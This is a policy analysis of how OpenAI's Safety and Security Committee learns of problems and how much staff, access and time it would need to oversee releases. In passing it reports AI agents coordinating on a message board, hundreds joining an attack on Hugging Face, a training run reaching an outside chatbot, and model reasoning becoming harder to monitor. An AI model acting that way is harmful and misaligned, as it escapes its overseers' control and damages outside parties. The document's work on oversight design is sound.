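OpenAI's agreements with the two states also require it to publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward its mission. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had not published one as of early September 2026. The restructuring took effect in late October 2025, so the first report was due around the end of October 2026.

Not For Private Gain listed eight topics that the report should cover, and several of them concern the SSC. It wants OpenAI to say:

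- what the committee's approval right covers;
- when and how the committee has delayed a release or required a safeguard;
- what part it played in the decisions that led to the Hugging Face incident, and how the company kept it informed;
- whether it reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon;
- how much money, how many people and what access to technology it has received, in figures that outsiders can compare from year to year.

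The agreements don't specifically require the report to discuss the SSC, at least as Not For Private Gain summarises them. OpenAI could comply with a report mostly about scientific progress and charitable grants. The campaigners expect the Foundation's grants to feature prominently, because OpenAI has been most willing to discuss that side of its work.

The company has to write the report, so management would be describing how well the committee oversees management, and the committee might see only a late draft. A separate statement by the SSC's members would be more credible, particularly if it included the questions they had asked that were still unanswered. They would have to leave out security details and some commercial ones, but they could still give the date somebody first told them about the message board.

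## Which channels can reach the committee without passing through management?

Company leadership briefs the SSC on major releases, so a problem that leadership hasn't noticed, or would rather not raise, has to reach the directors some other way. By late 2026, the other possible sources were employees, outside evaluators, government testers, the two state attorneys general, and the incident reports that developers must file with regulators. Information from most of these sources goes to OpenAI's executives or to a government office. Only two channels are publicly known to reach the committee: a letter sent straight to it, and the findings of at least one evaluator working inside the company.

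### What California's law does for employees

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some people who report dangers at a frontier developer. According to the text on FindLaw, a developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the state's rules for frontier developers. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing such risks, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Other employees are protected only when they report violations. The law applies only to employment contracts under California law, which probably excludes a researcher hired in London.

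A large developer must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. Each month, it must tell whoever made a report how the investigation is going and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any officer or director accused of wrongdoing in the report.

Whether those reports reach the SSC depends on who counts as a director. The statute means directors "of the large frontier developer". OpenAI's developer is the company, but the SSC belongs to the Foundation, a separate corporation. Read literally, the law requires the reports to go only to the company's board. In practice, most of the committee should still see them. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman sit on the company's board, Kolter has a right to whatever its directors regularly receive, and Christiano is an observer. So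 the channel works because the two boards overlap, which is the feature of OpenAI's structure that critics like least. A new committee member with no seat on the company's board would have no right under SB 53 to see the reports.

Management also runs the reporting process. Company employees receive the report, investigate it and write the response, and they can take up to three months to show any of it to a director. If major releases come about 110 days apart, a concern about one model could reach the board when the next is nearly ready. The chief executive, as an officer, also sees each report unless it accuses him. If only six people knew about the subject of an anonymous report, someone may soon work out who wrote it.

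An engineer could write directly to Kolter, but it isn't clear that SB 53 would protect them for doing so. The law covers reports to the attorney general, to a federal authority, to "a person with authority over the covered employee", and to another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Kolter is neither an employee nor a director of the company. Someone who can halt OpenAI's releases arguably has authority over the people who build them, but an engineer who relied on that argument would be risking their job. The law more clearly protects an employee who reports to the state than one who reports to the company's own safety committee.

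The law also limits what people can report. It counts a risk as catastrophic only if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The employees who saw agents using a message board in late May could hardly have known that it would lead to harm on that scale.

An evaluator who watched OpenAI break its *Preparedness Framework* during a training run might have no violation to report under SB 53. The law requires large developers to follow their published framework, and OpenAI wrote a separate, less strict document for this purpose, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Not For Private Gain found that this newer document leaves out the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a Critical level. The newer document also applies mainly to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and to internal ones only in some cases.

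The remedies are fairly strong for employees who qualify. An employee who sues has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. A judge can order temporary relief during the case, and must consider whether the punishment would scare other employees out of speaking up. But these remedies are available only in court, after the employee has been punished.

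### Other laws and company policies

Other laws mostly give employees a reporting channel outside the company. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, but unlike SB 53 it has no whistleblower section. In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the EU's AI Office takes confidential reports. Neither law requires reports to go to a board committee.

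A developer's own policy could easily give employees a way to reach the committee without going through management. The 2024 version of Anthropic's safety framework promised a route to the board for reports about the executive in charge of the framework, so that he wouldn't be investigating himself. OpenAI promises only to investigate concerns itself, which helps much less when the problem is an executive's decision than when it is a careless team.

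### The letter of October 2026

The best-documented warning to the SSC came from three former members of OpenAI's safety staff. OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around the end of September 2026, and on 8 October they published a letter to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council.

All three had worked on matters the committee cares about. Korbak was METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Balesni worked on the same investigation and on commitments between companies to keep models' reasoning readable. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

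OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

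The researchers gave more detail, and each described a different reason:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. The letter says she had been given access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported it within minutes when she opened a sensitive message by accident.
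- Balesni said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material outside the company, and had coordinated his work with board members and senior executives. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. The researchers' account is specific, but they have an obvious interest in it, and the three explanations differ enough that one motive may not account for them all. OpenAI may have good reasons to say little about former employees, but its silence leaves current employees to guess what the rule was. Korbak, Wang and Balesni's main complaint in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* is this uncertainty. They argue that nobody knows where the line is if conduct that was normal one month can be grounds for sudden dismissal the next. That discourages employees from raising the next alarm about as much whether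 or not the dismissals were fair.

SB 53 might not help Korbak if his conversations with METR were the only issue, because the law doesn't list outside evaluators as recipients. This is so even though OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate.

The letter also contains a technical warning that is easy to miss among the personal matters. Korbak and colleagues told the committee that the written reasoning of frontier models was becoming harder to monitor, and that Korbak had been looking for the cause of a drop in monitorability in Astra-class models. OpenAI relies heavily on monitoring in the research and internal-use stages, so a safeguard could be failing. The SSC should hear about problems like this, and it should have heard from Korbak while he still had the data, because by October he had no badge and no access to the evidence.

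As of early December there was no sign of a public reply from the committee. It may have replied privately, or asked management for its investigation file. It did receive the letter, which refers to the people "on this email thread", so employees can evidently find an address for the committee. Balesni's account also suggests that some researchers already talk to board members as part of their work.

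### Alarms in public

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

Management can't block a public resignation, but the person has to give up a job, and the warning usually comes late. It also tends to be vague. Robinson would have known better than almost anyone what OpenAI's safety reports left out, but a director who reads that the culture is broken doesn't learn which report to reopen, so Kolter would have to call him and ask.

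Employees can reduce the personal risk by acting together. The letter mentions a petition, Pacing the Frontier, that 394 OpenAI employees signed. A company can't easily dismiss that many people, but a petition works better for general demands than for reporting a specific incident, such as a skipped test.

### Outside evaluators

Outside groups have tested early versions of OpenAI's models before release since GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*. OpenAI's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* says the company uses the results in its own model review and publishes them in its safety reports where "possible and relevant". Testers reported their results, including bad ones, to management, and the committee received whatever results management passed on.

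The Hugging Face incident made developers willing to give independent evaluators more access. Anthropic pledged to host evaluators with employee-level access, and on 12 September Altman promised that OpenAI would give them ongoing, "employee-like" access. Later that month, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended that such assessments run continuously, that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and that all parties agree on clear ways to escalate concerns.

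On 16 November OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms are a good deal narrower than Altman's promise.

| Assessor | What it examines | A notable condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Assessors can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved |
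| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run, including what tests and monitors missed | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests pick up deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | OpenAI approves the staff and any extra access |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research has the largest announced team, six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR can set its own priorities within the run it is studying and will see samples of the model at different points in training, transcripts of the model's behaviour, and monitoring records.

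Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none had access to OpenAI's internal Slack. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to do it and the partners were credible, but concluded that it didn't meet Altman's commitment.

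The restriction on Apollo's conversations with OpenAI employees matters most for a committee that relies on others to raise concerns. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches an Apollo assessor, the assessor has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. An engineer might otherwise mention a worry informally to an assessor working nearby, but this rule brings management into that conversation. Mowshowitz also quotes a rule that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. That rule is there for a fair reason, since informal remarks can be wrong, and Apollo may at least say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

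Access to employees' Slack messages could matter a lot too. Two groups of employees saw the agents' message board before July, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know. METR might have found the agents' notes in transcripts from a training run, but the June sighting came during a hacking test, which METR's current scope wouldn't include. Someone who could search Slack might have found both sightings, if anyone had written about them there.

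Transluce's terms help the SSC most. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce can raise concerns with the SSC directly, and disputes go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the SSC. The SSC will receive the complete, unredacted findings. The public will get less, because OpenAI can ask for redactions and Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.

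This is the first publicly documented channel that should give the SSC detailed technical evidence from people whom management neither employs nor pays, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and workspace. Transluce will also report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. A director could learn as much from the refusals as from the findings, because they show what management didn't want examined.

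So far, the channel is a six-week pilot covering one set of tests. The pilot runs from early December 2026, so its final findings won't arrive before about mid-January. Transluce also chose the subject in negotiation with the company. An audit committee can tell its auditor to examine a particular account, but nothing in the announced terms lets the SSC tell Transluce to investigate, for example, why a paused training run restarted.

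### Governments and regulators

Government testers in the United States and Britain also examine OpenAI's models. They may spot dangerous capabilities that private evaluators can't, because they have access to classified knowledge about weapons. They share their results with OpenAI, but there is no public sign that they also send them to the SSC. Christiano, the only committee member who also has a role with the government testers, has to stay out of the US government's work on OpenAI. The simplest fix would be for OpenAI to let the testers send the committee a copy of whatever they send the company.

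The attorneys general of California and Delaware meet regularly with leaders of the Foundation and the company. These meetings are meant to inform the states, so information mostly goes to the attorneys general rather than to the committee. But SB 53 lets employees report to California's attorney general, whose office could in principle take a concern to Kolter without telling management, though nobody has said publicly that it would. The office has good reasons to keep what it knows confidential, since it might later sue the company, and regular meetings are a slow way to pass on urgent concerns.

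Developers also have to report serious incidents to regulators. SB 53 gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and the EU's code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days depending on the harm. Company employees write these reports, so they contain nothing that management doesn't already know. In early July, for example, OpenAI thought it had repaired a broken service, so it would have had little to report.

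A false report to California can bring a fine of up to $1 million. Lupia and McCubbins found that a source is more believable when it can be penalized for lying, so the committee might find a copy of the report a little more credible than a briefing. But $1 million isn't much to OpenAI, and the damage to its reputation would probably deter it more.

Altman called for faster incident reporting when he addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September. He wanted secure channels among governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). Sending the same reports to five directors would be far easier to arrange.

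### Which problems get through

In this table, "direct" means that the committee could hear without anyone in management passing the information on.

| Channel | Missed capability | Failed safeguard | Incident in training or internal use | Broken safety framework |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employee writes to the SSC | Direct, if anyone noticed | Direct | Direct | Direct |
| Anonymous reports under SB 53 | Through management | Through management | Through management | Through management, if the law covers the breach |
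| Evaluators inside OpenAI | Mostly outside their scope | Direct, for what they study | Direct, for what they study | Only by chance |
| Government testers | Through management | Through management | None | None |
| Attorneys general | None | None | Possible, if an employee tells them | Possible, if an employee tells them |
| Incident reports to regulators | None | Through management, after harm | Through management | None |
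| Resignations and the press | Direct but late | Direct but late | Direct but late | Direct but late |

A dangerous capability that the company's tests missed is the hardest kind of problem for the committee to learn about. Government testers are the outsiders most likely to find one, but they report their findings to management. If they miss it too, and no employee notices anything odd, the committee won't learn of it until someone outside the company encounters it.

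Incidents that employees see but don't understand are nearly as bad. The SSC would have learned of the message board only if someone who thought it unimportant had written to the directors anyway, or if an evaluator had happened to read the right transcripts.

Somebody usually knows when a rule has been broken. To find out, the committee depends almost entirely on one employee deciding to write to it. That employee would have uncertain legal protection and would be writing soon after three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute over whom they could talk to and about what.

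### Who reads what arrives

Someone has to sort and check the warnings the committee receives. If it has no staff, the directors must do this themselves, leave it to the company, or hire outsiders for the task.

The October letter shows how much work it can take to investigate a single alarm. To judge the dismissals, someone would need OpenAI's investigation file, the information-sharing rules in force in the summer, and separate interviews with the researchers, their managers and METR. Investigating the warning about monitoring would take different skills, because someone would have to find out how much less readable Astra's reasoning had become, when management learned of it, and whether the monitors still caught what they were supposed to catch.

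Christiano and Kolter could do the technical part, but it might easily take most of the time they have for the committee that month. Asking the company would be quicker. But Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety told him he was no longer trusted, and the leaders of the company's main risk areas report to her. The committee would be asking one side of the dispute to assess the other side's warning. That is unfair to the researchers and hardly fairer to her, because few people would believe her if she cleared the company.

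An outside law firm could conduct the interviews and keep names confidential, which is how boards normally handle accusations about executives. The firm probably couldn't tell whether a drop in monitorability was dangerous. METR or Apollo could, but only if OpenAI gave them access, and METR would be a witness in Korbak's case.

The directors could also read only the alarms that look serious. That works for a report that a model has escaped, but it would probably have missed the early signs of the Hugging Face incident, because each looked minor on its own.

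## How much staff, access and time would a committee need?

Nobody has published how many hours the SSC's members work or how much they have to do, so any estimate rests partly on assumptions. The calculation below is simple enough that readers can change any number they disagree with and redo it.

### How many hours the directors have

OpenAI's nonprofit reported that one of its directors worked five hours a week in 2024. That is 260 hours a year, close to the roughly 250 that US company directors typically report in surveys by the National Association of Corporate Directors. Five members working that much would have 1,300 hours a year in total. If their other board duties took half of that time, the committee would get 650 hours.

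OpenAI doesn't publish a list of the models the committee reviews. In the year to early December 2026, at least four models reached a release decision: GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Astra (which OpenAI held back) and GPT-6 Cyber (listed on OpenAI's *Safety* news page for 5 November). The number is probably higher, because this list leaves out smaller models and any version between 5.3 and 6. Ten a year is a reasonable high estimate. OpenAI also disclosed at least two serious incidents, the July break-in at Hugging Face and the September training run that contacted an outside chatbot.

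If incidents, complaints and general policy take half of the committee's time, each member has about 16 hours for each release when there are four a year, and six and a half hours when there are ten.

A system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a model, can run to more than 200 pages, which would take about ten hours to read at 20 pages an hour. A director could finish it and have six hours left for meetings and questions if the company released four models a year, but couldn't finish it if there were ten releases. The card is also the company's own summary, so reading every page doesn't verify the company's claims.

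### How many records somebody would have to read

Checking means looking at the records behind the summary, such as transcripts of what a model did during a test. Nobody can read them all, but a random sample can reveal a lot. If a share p of the records contains a certain kind of failure, a reviewer who reads n of them at random will see at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance of seeing one, the reviewer needs

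n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p),

which is roughly 3/p when failures are rare.

| Share of records with the failure | Records to read | Time at ten minutes each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 299 | 50 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 499 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 4,993 hours |

Ten minutes per transcript is a guess, but a plausible one. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident received over a thousand transcripts and spent six days at OpenAI. If they had divided the transcripts among themselves and read for eight hours a day, they would have had at most nine minutes for each. Some agents work for hours and produce very long transcripts. If each transcript took half an hour, every figure in the last column would triple.

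The directors could therefore look for a fairly common failure themselves, but a single search for a one-in-a-thousand failure would take three-quarters of the committee's time for the year. One full-time person could do the same search in just under four months.

If none of 299 sampled records contains the failure, the committee can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, but a million records could still contain nearly 10,000 failures. The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise every failure they see. In June, responders at OpenAI saw agents using a message board and judged that the test could go on. A reviewer who recognises only half of the failures would have to read 598 records to reach the same confidence.

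Where a reviewer looks can matter more than how much they read. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the July message board took part in the attack on Hugging Face. A reviewer who read the transcripts of four of those 1,200 agents that week, picked at random, would have had a 97% chance of finding an attacker. If those 1,200 were 1% of all the agents OpenAI was running, a random sample from the whole company would have needed about 510 transcripts for a 95% chance. It makes sense to sample most heavily where models have the most freedom and the fewest monitors watch them.

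To do that, the reviewer needs a complete list of what is running. OpenAI may now have one, because in November it announced Control Room, which it describes as a way to track and stop AI workloads. If Control Room covers OpenAI's own training runs and tests, read-only access to it might be the most useful thing the company could give the committee.

Sampling will almost certainly miss something that happens once in a million records, and it can't make up for a test that nobody ran.

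### What AI changes, and who should control it

An AI model can read every transcript and flag the suspicious ones for review. Suppose 100 out of a million transcripts contain a serious failure, and the model flags 80 of them along with 0.5% of the harmless transcripts. It would flag about 5,080 transcripts in total, of which only 1.6% contain a serious failure.

A person reading transcripts flagged by an AI, picked at random, would need to read 189 of them for a 95% chance of seeing a real failure. That takes about 32 hours, compared with nearly 5,000 without the AI. A committee with two or three good engineers could now do checks that would have needed a large department a few years ago.

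But the calculation depends on what the reviewing model flags. If the team under review writes the model's instructions or sets its threshold, that team decides which transcripts the committee's staff see. Even without bad faith, engineers tired of false alarms might lower the sensitivity to one kind of behaviour so far that none of the 5,080 flagged transcripts contain it, and the staff would miss it even if they read every one.

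The reviewing model could also share the faults of the model it is checking, particularly if one is a version of the other. In his statement on joining the board, Christiano warned that the way developers now train agents could motivate those agents to undermine human control and hide the evidence. It would be unwise to use such an agent, or a closely related model, as the only reviewer of the agent's records.

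The committee's staff should therefore write their own instructions for the reviewing model, run it themselves, and use a second developer's model for some of the work if security rules allow. They also need to know what the model misses. They can test this by hiding known failures among the records, which takes much less work than reading unflagged transcripts at random. Staff would have to read about 149,000 of those transcripts to find one of the 20 missed failures. If they hide 30 fake incidents and the model flags 24, it probably catches between 61% and 92% of incidents like those. It could still miss kinds of failure that nobody thought to fake.

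Under its terms with OpenAI, Transluce can use some of its own tools and tests on the models it examines, but OpenAI chooses which evaluations Transluce sees.

### From hours to people

Reviewing one release properly might take 500 hours:

- 40 hours to read the company's reports and safety arguments;
- 100 hours to read two samples of 299 records;
- 300 hours to repeat part of a search for a dangerous capability;
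- 60 hours to interview evaluators and write up the options for directors.

The other work doesn't depend on the number of releases. The table assumes two serious incidents and a dozen complaints a year, as well as 20 hours a week spent checking that monitors are running and that management has kept its promises.

| Work | Assumed time | Hours a year, 4 releases | Hours a year, 10 releases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
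| Releases | 500 hours each | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Serious incidents | 400 hours each | 800 | 800 |
| Complaints | 60 hours each | 720 | 720 |
| Routine checks | 20 hours a week | 1,040 | 1,040 |
| Total | | 4,560 | 7,560 |
| Full-time staff, at 1,600 hours each | | 2.9 | 4.7 |

The committee would need three to five people, plus someone to lead them. Even at the low end, the work would take seven times the 650 hours that the directors are assumed to have. If the directors gave the committee all 1,300 of their hours, the work would still take three and a half times the hours available.

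These figures are more likely too low than too high. Apollo Research's assessment alone, at six people for four months, comes to two years of one person's work, or about 3,200 hours. That is more than the whole release budget in the low case. A small staff would have to commission an assessment of that size rather than do it itself.

The committee's six staff would repeat only a small part of the work done by OpenAI's 200 or so safety staff, and would choose that part to show how far to trust the rest. Repeating all of it with six people would arguably add little. They could also find weaknesses in a test by reading how it was done. METR (2025) reviewed how OpenAI had tested whether its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download, could be made more dangerous. It found, for instance, that OpenAI could have tested this more thoroughly by training the model on biology data closer to the questions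 in the test.

OpenAI reported adopting nine of METR's 17 recommendations and gave METR its reasons for rejecting the other eight. METR thinks OpenAI at least partly addressed all six of the most urgent ones. That is a good result for a review that didn't redo the experiments, but OpenAI decided which advice to take. If the committee had commissioned the review, it could have read OpenAI's reasons and insisted on some of the rejected recommendations.

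### Would another expert director do more?

An expert on the committee may well be more useful than several staff. A director has a vote, can call the chief executive, and is harder to put off with a vague answer than a junior analyst. An expert director also knows which questions matter. Christiano might ask within ten minutes why nobody had tested a model with better tools, while a less experienced analyst could spend a month on the test results without thinking of it. Expert directors also avoid a problem Malbin found in Congress, where members increasingly left negotiations to their staff.

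Fan and Nguyen go further, proposing a law that would fill all three seats on an AI company's safety committee with independent directors who are experts in AI safety. They still expect these directors to rely on in-house and outside experts and to require periodic audits. They concede that this would be expensive for startups, which is a fair concern for a company with 30 employees but not for OpenAI.

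A committee with no technical members should probably recruit one before it hires staff, because otherwise no member can judge the staff's work. The SSC already has two, Christiano and Kolter. Under the assumptions above, they have 260 hours a year between them for the committee, about half of what one release needs. They could both work much longer hours, but a third expert director would still add less than a few full-time staff working on the questions those two want answered.

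### Four ways to get the work done

The committee could hire a small permanent team (a secretariat), borrow employees from the company, have an internal audit unit report to it, or retain an outside auditor.

| | Secretariat | Borrowed employees | Internal audit unit | Outside auditor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independence | High, if the committee controls pay and dismissal | Low, since they return to company managers | Depends on who can dismiss its head | High, unless it depends on the company for work or access |
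| Technical skill | Good, if the pay competes | Very good and up to date | Uneven, as few people know both auditing and AI | Very good in its own speciality |
| Access | Whatever the rules grant | Immediate | Broad | Whatever the contract grants |
| Speed | Days | Days | Six to eight weeks for a narrow review | Weeks or months |
| Rough yearly cost | $4–6 million | Free to the Foundation | $4–6 million, paid by the company | $2 million for an assessment of Apollo's size |
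| Risk of leaks | Slightly higher | Unchanged | Slightly higher | Higher, because it usually publishes |

The cost estimates assume $1 million a year for each person, including overheads. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI was offering its next head of preparedness a base salary of $550,000 plus equity, so $1 million should be enough to hire good people but not always the best.

Employees borrowed from the company would be excellent guides to its systems but poor judges of their colleagues, particularly after the October dismissals and the disputed break-up of the Preparedness team. An engineer on loan might not know which manager they would return to. Borrowing employees is still tempting because clause 13 of the California memorandum makes them free.

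An internal audit unit is best at routine questions, such as whether the company ran every test its framework requires. The unit could answer to the SSC if OpenAI agreed, but its head would have to know that executives couldn't dismiss them or cut their budget without the SSC's consent.

Outside auditors bring skills that no small team can keep on its payroll, but OpenAI's current programme of embedded assessments shows the difficulties of relying on them. Nearly three months passed between Altman's promise of access in September and Transluce's first week on site. OpenAI also set the agenda. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company published four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow. One principle gives OpenAI time to fix problems before assessors publish them. The delay is sensible for a security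 flaw that criminals could exploit, but there is no good reason to make the SSC wait for the findings too.

Access can also shrink after the work begins. In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the scope of Apollo's assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*. Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definite conclusion, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo Research had warned in September, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), that such assessments might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings carried little weight in decisions.

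Without the contract, outsiders can't tell who is right about the scope. But if the SSC had hired Apollo, the committee would have written the scope, and the company would have had to explain any refusal to the body that can halt its releases. The dispute was days old on 5 December, so it is too early to say whether the SSC will intervene.

An outside auditor can also have mixed motives, because one that might later sell itself to the company has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. The committee could require its auditors to rule out such a sale for a few years.

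A secretariat is the best arrangement to start with, because the other three need somebody to direct them. Without a secretariat, the directors themselves would have to choose the auditor's questions, notice when the auditor's access was too narrow, and read its findings. A secretariat can also borrow employees as guides and hire auditors for the hardest tests.

### What others have asked for

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Tyler Whitmer proposed much of this but gave no numbers. He wanted the nonprofit to hire management for the SSC, and said it would be a good sign if the committee had dedicated staff who reported to it. He also hoped that the committee would use its right to the company's resources, that the second nonprofit-only director would have real expertise in AI safety, and that OpenAI would publish the committee's exact powers. Christiano's appointment arguably meets the request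 for an expert.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Whitmer for 80,000 Hours, suggested that the nonprofit might need two chief executives, one for its grants and one for the SSC's work. Not For Private Gain later asked for one independent chief executive with expertise in both philanthropy and overseeing the company. Having one chief executive would be simpler, but that person would also have to run a very large grant programme, which could easily take up their whole working week. A sharp critic of OpenAI told the Associated Press in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if Kolter's group could hire staff.

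The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the closest thing to an official standard. Companies that sign it agree to assign responsibility for overseeing the most serious risks, for example to a board committee. Anyone with this responsibility should have appropriate resources, which the code lists as people, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power.

The code doesn't specify how much of each is appropriate or require overseers to have staff who are independent of management, so a company could argue that briefings from its own employees are enough. That argument would be hard to make for a committee whose part-time members must cover all of safety and security. The list is still useful to the SSC, because staff would need information to choose which tests to repeat and computing power to repeat them.

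### A minimum version

The arrangement below is an inference from the workload estimate and the failures at OpenAI and elsewhere. No law or agreement requires it, and a committee overseeing a smaller developer could manage with less.

The committee would have six full-time staff: a head, two evaluators who can repeat tests for dangerous capabilities and misalignment, a security engineer who checks isolation and monitoring, an investigator who handles complaints, and an engineer who runs the sampling and the AI review tools.

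The committee would hire the head of its staff, who would hire the rest. The Foundation's full board would be a worse choice to hire the head, because nine of its eleven directors also sit on the company's board. Three of the committee's five members do too, and they could form a majority on their own. Dismissing the head should therefore require the consent of Kolter or Christiano as well as a majority vote, with notice to the two attorneys general.

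Staff can be dismissed, but they can also become too sympathetic to the company they oversee. Someone who shares an office with OpenAI's researchers and hopes to join them one day will be reluctant to accuse them of carelessness. The staff should own no OpenAI shares and should agree not to work for the company for at least a year after they leave. Both rules would make hiring harder, since people with these skills can get equity almost anywhere else. The Foundation would have to make up some of the difference in cash.

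The committee's budget would be $10 million a year, with $6 million for staff, $3 million for outside tests and $1 million for equipment and other costs. The testing money would pay for one assessment the size of Apollo's and a smaller one. Large tests could use much more than $1 million of computing power, so the company should supply it free, as it does for Transluce. The committee should fix the budget for several years at a time, so that nobody can cut it after an unwelcome report.

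**Access.** OpenAI says its outside assessors can get model checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), source code, training and test data, monitoring systems, and discussions with researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. Committee staff should get all of this by default, plus the list of everything running and the internal channels where employees discuss incidents. They should be able to speak to any employee without a manager's approval, and to keep copies of records on systems the company can't alter. The Senate's investigators couldn't keep copies this way at the CIA.

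Managers and employees would be most likely to become guarded here. The committee's staff could reduce this by not reading private messages and by letting managers correct factual mistakes before a report goes to the directors. They could also treat problems that a team reports promptly quite differently from those it hides. People would probably still be somewhat less candid, but in the earlier worked example, staff were worth having unless briefings became much less informative.

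Leaks are also a risk, because the staff would know enough to damage OpenAI commercially or help someone steal a model. Six more people with access would be a modest increase, though. The committee could also keep the most sensitive material, such as details of how to get past a safeguard, on the company's secure machines and copy only the rest.

The committee could order a test, or ask for more effort on an old one, and the company would have to comply or explain in writing within a week why it wouldn't. If the company did neither, the committee would have a reason to withhold approval.

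The directors would have at least ten working days between receiving a complete set of documents and making a decision. The staff could do 300 of the 500 hours of work for a release, the repeated testing, before those ten days begin. Four staff members could finish the other 200 hours in about eight working days, leaving the directors two days to read the result.

Staff have to start work before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Ten days might not be enough for a model like Astra, which needs stronger safeguards because of its hacking ability.

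A company racing its competitors would object to a two-week wait, but the review might not delay the release if the company handed over the documents while it was still preparing the launch. The committee could also waive the wait for an urgent fix, as long as it recorded why. Companies that finish their safety documents just before launch, which is a problem in itself, would be the most likely to be delayed the full two weeks.

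**Reporting.** The company would have to tell the staff about certain events within a fixed time, whether or not anyone thought them serious.

| Event | Deadline |
| --- | --- |
| A model gets into a system outside the company | 24 hours |
| A model reaches the internet, or another agent, without permission | 3 days |
| Someone finds a test or training run that should have had a monitor and didn't | 3 days |
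| The company can't rule out a Critical capability | 3 days |
| The company makes an exception to its safety framework | Before it takes effect |
| The company restarts a training run that it paused for safety reasons | Before the restart |
| A senior safety employee leaves, or a safety team is reorganised | 7 days |

An engineer can observe these triggers without judging how important they are. An OpenAI team saw unauthorised internet access in late May. Under this rule, the committee's staff would have heard about it by early June, about a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

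A rule like this would produce many reports about minor issues. That is another reason to have staff to screen them, since five directors who received every report would soon stop reading them.

Before each decision, the head of staff would give the committee a written recommendation, with the main doubts on the first page. If the committee disagreed, it would write down why, and the attorneys general could ask to see both documents.

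Staff could make things worse. A weak committee could point to its six experts and their long reports as proof of careful oversight while approving everything as before. Regulators and the public might then trust it more than a committee known to have no staff. A written record is meant for this case, because it would leave evidence if the directors ignored a clear warning. It wouldn't give them courage, but the prospect of explaining their decision to an attorney general might make them more willing to delay a release.
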